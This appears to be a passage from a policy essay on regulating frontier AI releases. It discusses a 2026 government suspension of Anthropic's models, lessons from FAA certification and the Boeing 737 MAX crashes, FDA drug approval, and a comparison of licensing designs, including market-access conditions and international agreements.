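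Coverage was worse, because no Chinese developer needed a licence from the Commerce Department. The Chinese company Z.ai released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after Anthropic's models went offline, and promoted it as available across borders. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) calls this a response to the order. That may be true of the marketing, but Z.ai couldn't have trained the model in a day.

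They also report that Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of the use of top models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many companies' models. Their share was below 2% in late 2024, so a two-week-old order can't explain much of the growth, but the growth does show that many customers were already using alternatives. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the controls could slow American companies and give Chinese rivals a victory. A single 19-day delay is short compared with the American lead, but foreign customers may remember for much longer that they lost access in one evening.

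Nobody could have predicted the standard, because no published rule specified how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards had to be to justify suspending access. The letter also gave Anthropic no details of the security concern. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt all new frontier releases, since no developer can yet make a model that resists every technique for bypassing its safeguards.

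The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had said in three earlier opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked that power. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, a more conventional route, listing the models as controlled items, was probably unavailable because the administration had rescinded the necessary rule. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

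Publishing a standard afterwards would have helped, but the administration finalised its review framework in August and kept it secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished in September. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covered as an open question.

The controls also gave companies more reason to court officials. Altman discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick two days before its limited release. In July the government began to decide which organisations could have early access to new models, although a White House official denied that it approves releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report). The Center for American Progress fears that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing one from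 a competitor in which his family had invested. It has no evidence that this has happened. But the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts, so outsiders could not easily tell a safety decision from a punishment.

The report that led to the order came from Amazon, another AI developer, which is a major investor in Anthropic and had little reason to want Fable 5 gone. But if one company's report can get another company's product taken off the market within days, a less friendly rival will eventually try to use a report that way.

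### Support and criticism

The administration's defence was that these models were unusually dangerous. A source told Axios that the government stepped in over GPT-5.6 because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Another official said Anthropic's model should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems.

Some critics accept part of this. The Center for American Progress thinks that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Graylin and Rosenwasser agree that a hostile user could do real damage to banks and infrastructure if such a model's safeguards failed. Transformer argues that private companies shouldn't decide alone which risks society must bear, but it calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" and says it produced the worst version of a licensing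 regime. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

Others object to any power of this kind. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, had warned that a regulatory choke point inevitably becomes a tool of political power, and preferred that companies voluntarily share new models a few weeks before release. According to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026), some people in the industry began to miss the regulation of the Biden years.

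The intervention changed what a company stood to lose by ignoring a request to wait. Anthropic ignored one and lost its best models for 19 days. OpenAI then accepted one, though it said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Reddy points out in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that, within weeks, a voluntary system had shaped how two of the most powerful models reached the public.

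But Anthropic was penalized for defying officials, not for being careless. It had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the American and British governments and outside testers, and this did not protect it. Developers would learn less from the episode about how much to spend on safeguards than about how often to contact the Commerce Department.

### How an airliner gets its certificate

Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to approve the design of every new type of airliner before American airlines can fly it. The manufacturer applies for approval and agrees with the FAA on which rules the aircraft must meet and how the manufacturer will show that it meets them. The manufacturer then carries out analyses, ground tests and flight tests. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a type certificate for the design. The factory needs its own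 approval, and so does each aircraft it builds.

Aircraft safety standards are public and often numerical, while AI has no comparable numerical standard yet. For example, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should be expected less than once in a billion flight hours, and no single fault should be able to cause it.

Aircraft certification meets the coverage condition well. An Airbus needs the FAA's approval before an American airline can fly it, and a Boeing needs European approval before a European airline can. Each regulator relies on much of the other's work but can refuse approval, so neither company can win customers in the other's market by skipping certification. American passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a crash that killed more than one person, though better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed.

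### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people. The FAA had certified the aircraft in March 2017, about five years after Boeing applied.

Competition had shaped the design from the start. In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, which would have taken years longer. In July 2011 American Airlines, until then a loyal Boeing customer, agreed to buy hundreds of Airbus jets. Boeing decided within weeks to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

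The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. It relied on a single sensor. In both crashes that sensor gave a false reading, and the software repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

In its final report, published in September 2020, a House of Representatives committee found that pressure to compete with the A320neo had affected Boeing's decisions. Airlines didn't want to pay for simulator training, and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed it. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present MCAS as a minor change. Boeing asked the FAA to leave the software out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who decided on training did not know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. Boeing admitted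 in a 2021 settlement that two of its employees had deceived those officials.

The FAA also relied on Boeing's own staff. It has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises the manufacturer's employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees, and 39% of those who answered a 2016 company survey said they had experienced undue pressure. The same conflict of interest weakened the pollution audits in Gujarat, though at Boeing it arose within a single company.

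Competition alone can't explain Boeing's crashes. Airbus faced the same competition, put new engines on an old design, and worked under a regulator that delegates, but its A320neo had no similar crashes. Boeing also made specific engineering mistakes, such as relying on one sensor and assuming pilots would react to a fault within about four seconds.

But the case shows that applying a rule to every competitor is not enough. Boeing could not gain an advantage by flying without a certificate, so it tried to get one with less scrutiny and less pilot training. An AI licensing authority would face the same problem if it let developers' employees approve parts of their own models. Amodei's plan would use a government agency or private evaluators that the government authorises and inspects, which is better, provided that developers don't choose and pay the evaluators.

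The FAA also lets a manufacturer certify a changed version of an approved aircraft partly under older rules, which made a new version of the 737 much more attractive to Boeing than a new aircraft. AI developers update their models constantly. If only a "new" model needed a licence, they would have good reason to call each new model an update, so the licensing requirement would have to depend on how much a model's capabilities had changed.

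After the second crash, China grounded the 737 MAX first, the European Union followed the next day, and the FAA waited a day longer. The FAA's grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing about $20 billion. Several independent regulators can therefore protect passengers when one is too close to the industry it regulates. They also make a very large penalty possible, though that prospect did not deter Boeing, which had underestimated the danger.

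Congress later gave the FAA a say in which of a manufacturer's employees could act on the agency's behalf, and set penalties for supervisors who interfered with them.

### Drug companies compete under a licence

Drug companies also race each other, and being first can be worth billions, but none can sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Amodei estimates that the American or European process usually takes seven to eight years. He wants faster approval because he expects AI to produce many more good drugs than the current system can handle.

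Companies tolerate the wait partly because foreign rivals face it too, and partly because patents protect them. Since 1984, American law has also restored up to five years of the patent time companies lose to testing and review. AI developers have no such protection. Competitors can train on a model's outputs soon after release, and a patent would be little use for a product that is outdated within a year.

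The FDA also works to deadlines, aiming to decide on most standard applications within about ten months of accepting them and on priority ones within six. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons than drugs approved at other times. FDA officials disputed the data. If the finding is right, a deadline that makes a review predictable can also lead reviewers to rush.

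### Designs for AI

Lawmakers can combine the designs below, but each is assessed separately in the table. The assessments assume that one country adopts the design, unless it requires more than one.

| Design | Coverage | Timing | Predictability | Independence | Who could still escape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability threshold | Companies of any size, but only in that country | Good | Good if the standard is public | Depends on who runs the tests | A developer abroad, or one that hides what its model can do |
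| Review deadline | No change | Good | Good | Weak if the agency is short of staff | A developer whose review runs out of time |
| Duties that start when competitors are bound | Good once they start | Very good | Poor, since nobody knows the date | Fair | Everyone until the duties start |
| Condition on market access | Foreign companies that sell there | Good | Good if the standard is public | Exposed to trade disputes | A developer that sells elsewhere or publishes its weights |
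| Antitrust permission | Only companies that join | Good among members | Depends on the agreement | Weak, since members police themselves | Any company that stays out |
| Fixed wait before a model helps build its successor | Developers in that country | Good | Very good | Good | A developer abroad, or one that conceals internal use |
| Verified international agreement | Best, if the main rivals join | Good | Good | Exposed to diplomacy | A country that stays out, or a secret project |

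A capability threshold covers a small company with a dangerous model, which a threshold based on revenue or computing power can miss. Executive Order 14409 takes this approach for cyber capabilities, but its benchmark is classified, so developers can't plan around it. The authority could publish the standard without publishing the questions, just as driving examiners say what a candidate must be able to do but not which streets the test will use. A developer that wanted to stay below the threshold might test its models half-heartedly, so someone else would have to run the decisive tests. A model can also cross the threshold after release, when users give it better tools.

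The effect of a review deadline depends heavily on what happens if the agency misses it. Under OpenAI's June plan, the developer could then go ahead. Suppose four companies each submit six models a year and each review takes one team 20 days. One team can review about 18 models a year, so at least 6 of the 24 would be released unreviewed, and the companies would have little reason to want a second team. If a missed deadline meant refusal instead, they would probably lobby for a bigger agency, but a hostile government could stop releases by doing nothing. Paying for the reviewers through fixed fees would make either version safer, since Congress could not weaken the rule by cutting the agency's budget.

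If duties start only when competitors are also bound, nobody has to go first, but the duties may never start. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Several have not, so it has never entered into force. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer needed ratification by only 11 countries that together used two-thirds of those chemicals, and it took effect within two years.

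A similar share would be harder to choose for AI. The United States has roughly nine times as much computing power for AI as China, so a trigger of two-thirds of the world's computing power might be met without China. American companies would then have to follow a rule that did not bind the competitor they worry about most. To prevent this, the trigger would need to name China, which would give Beijing a veto over when the rule took effect for American companies.

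Conditions on market access apply to foreign companies even without their governments' consent. Under Hassabis's proposal, any developer that wanted American customers would have to pass the same test. China's pre-release rules already work this way, and Graylin and Rosenwasser report that more than 700 models had completed the required filing by the end of 2025. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave them a reason to join.

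Open-weight models are the main gap in a mandatory rule. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, so controls have to work at other chokepoints. An American law could stop cloud companies from hosting an unapproved model, which would keep it from most large business customers. But the law could not stop someone from running a downloaded copy at home, and it would not slow research inside a Chinese company. It therefore protects careful American developers from losing domestic customers much better than from losing the technical lead.

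Antitrust permission would let companies agree to take precautions that each is afraid to take alone. American law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts condemn some of them, such as agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Courts might treat an agreement to delay new models the same way, and good intentions might not protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

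Companies can usually share safety research, develop common tests and jointly ask Congress for a law. They probably need permission only for steps that hold products back. Congress could allow these steps for a limited time, under a regulator's supervision, and with the terms made public.

The car industry shows why agreements between competitors need supervision. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research agreement on pollution controls to delay the introduction of those controls. The companies settled without admitting it. AI companies could likewise agree to wait for the slowest member before adopting an expensive safeguard. A company that refused to join, whether xAI or Moonshot, could continue as before and take the members' customers.

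Amodei proposed a fixed wait of 60 to 90 days before a model helps to build its successor. The regulator would not have to judge whether the model was safe, so a company would gain little from lobbying over a particular case. The wait would have to start when the model reached a certain level of capability, or a company could keep the model officially unfinished while its researchers used an early version. The rule would also have to cover competitors' models. Otherwise OpenAI's researchers could use a new Claude model on the day it went on sale, while Anthropic's researchers still had to wait.

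Checking compliance with the wait would require detailed records of which models a company's researchers use, and probably evaluators inside the company. A Chinese developer could ignore the wait. That matters more than it would for a delay in sales, because the wait slows American developers' research even if they can still use their older models.

Only an international agreement could bind the Chinese competitors that American developers cite most often, and it would need terms that inspectors can check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that AI development and deployment can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Large data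 centres are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to check what runs inside them, and a way to develop AI with far less computing power could make a hidden project possible.

Amodei would start with a coalition of democracies that share advanced chips, deny them to other countries, and gradually admit any country that meets their standards. This would slow rivals that stay out while giving them a reason to join. But China would be outside at first, and it might respond to losing access to chips by building its own faster. Until it joined, members would still face the competitor that worries them most, and they could sustain strict rules only while the chip controls kept them ahead.
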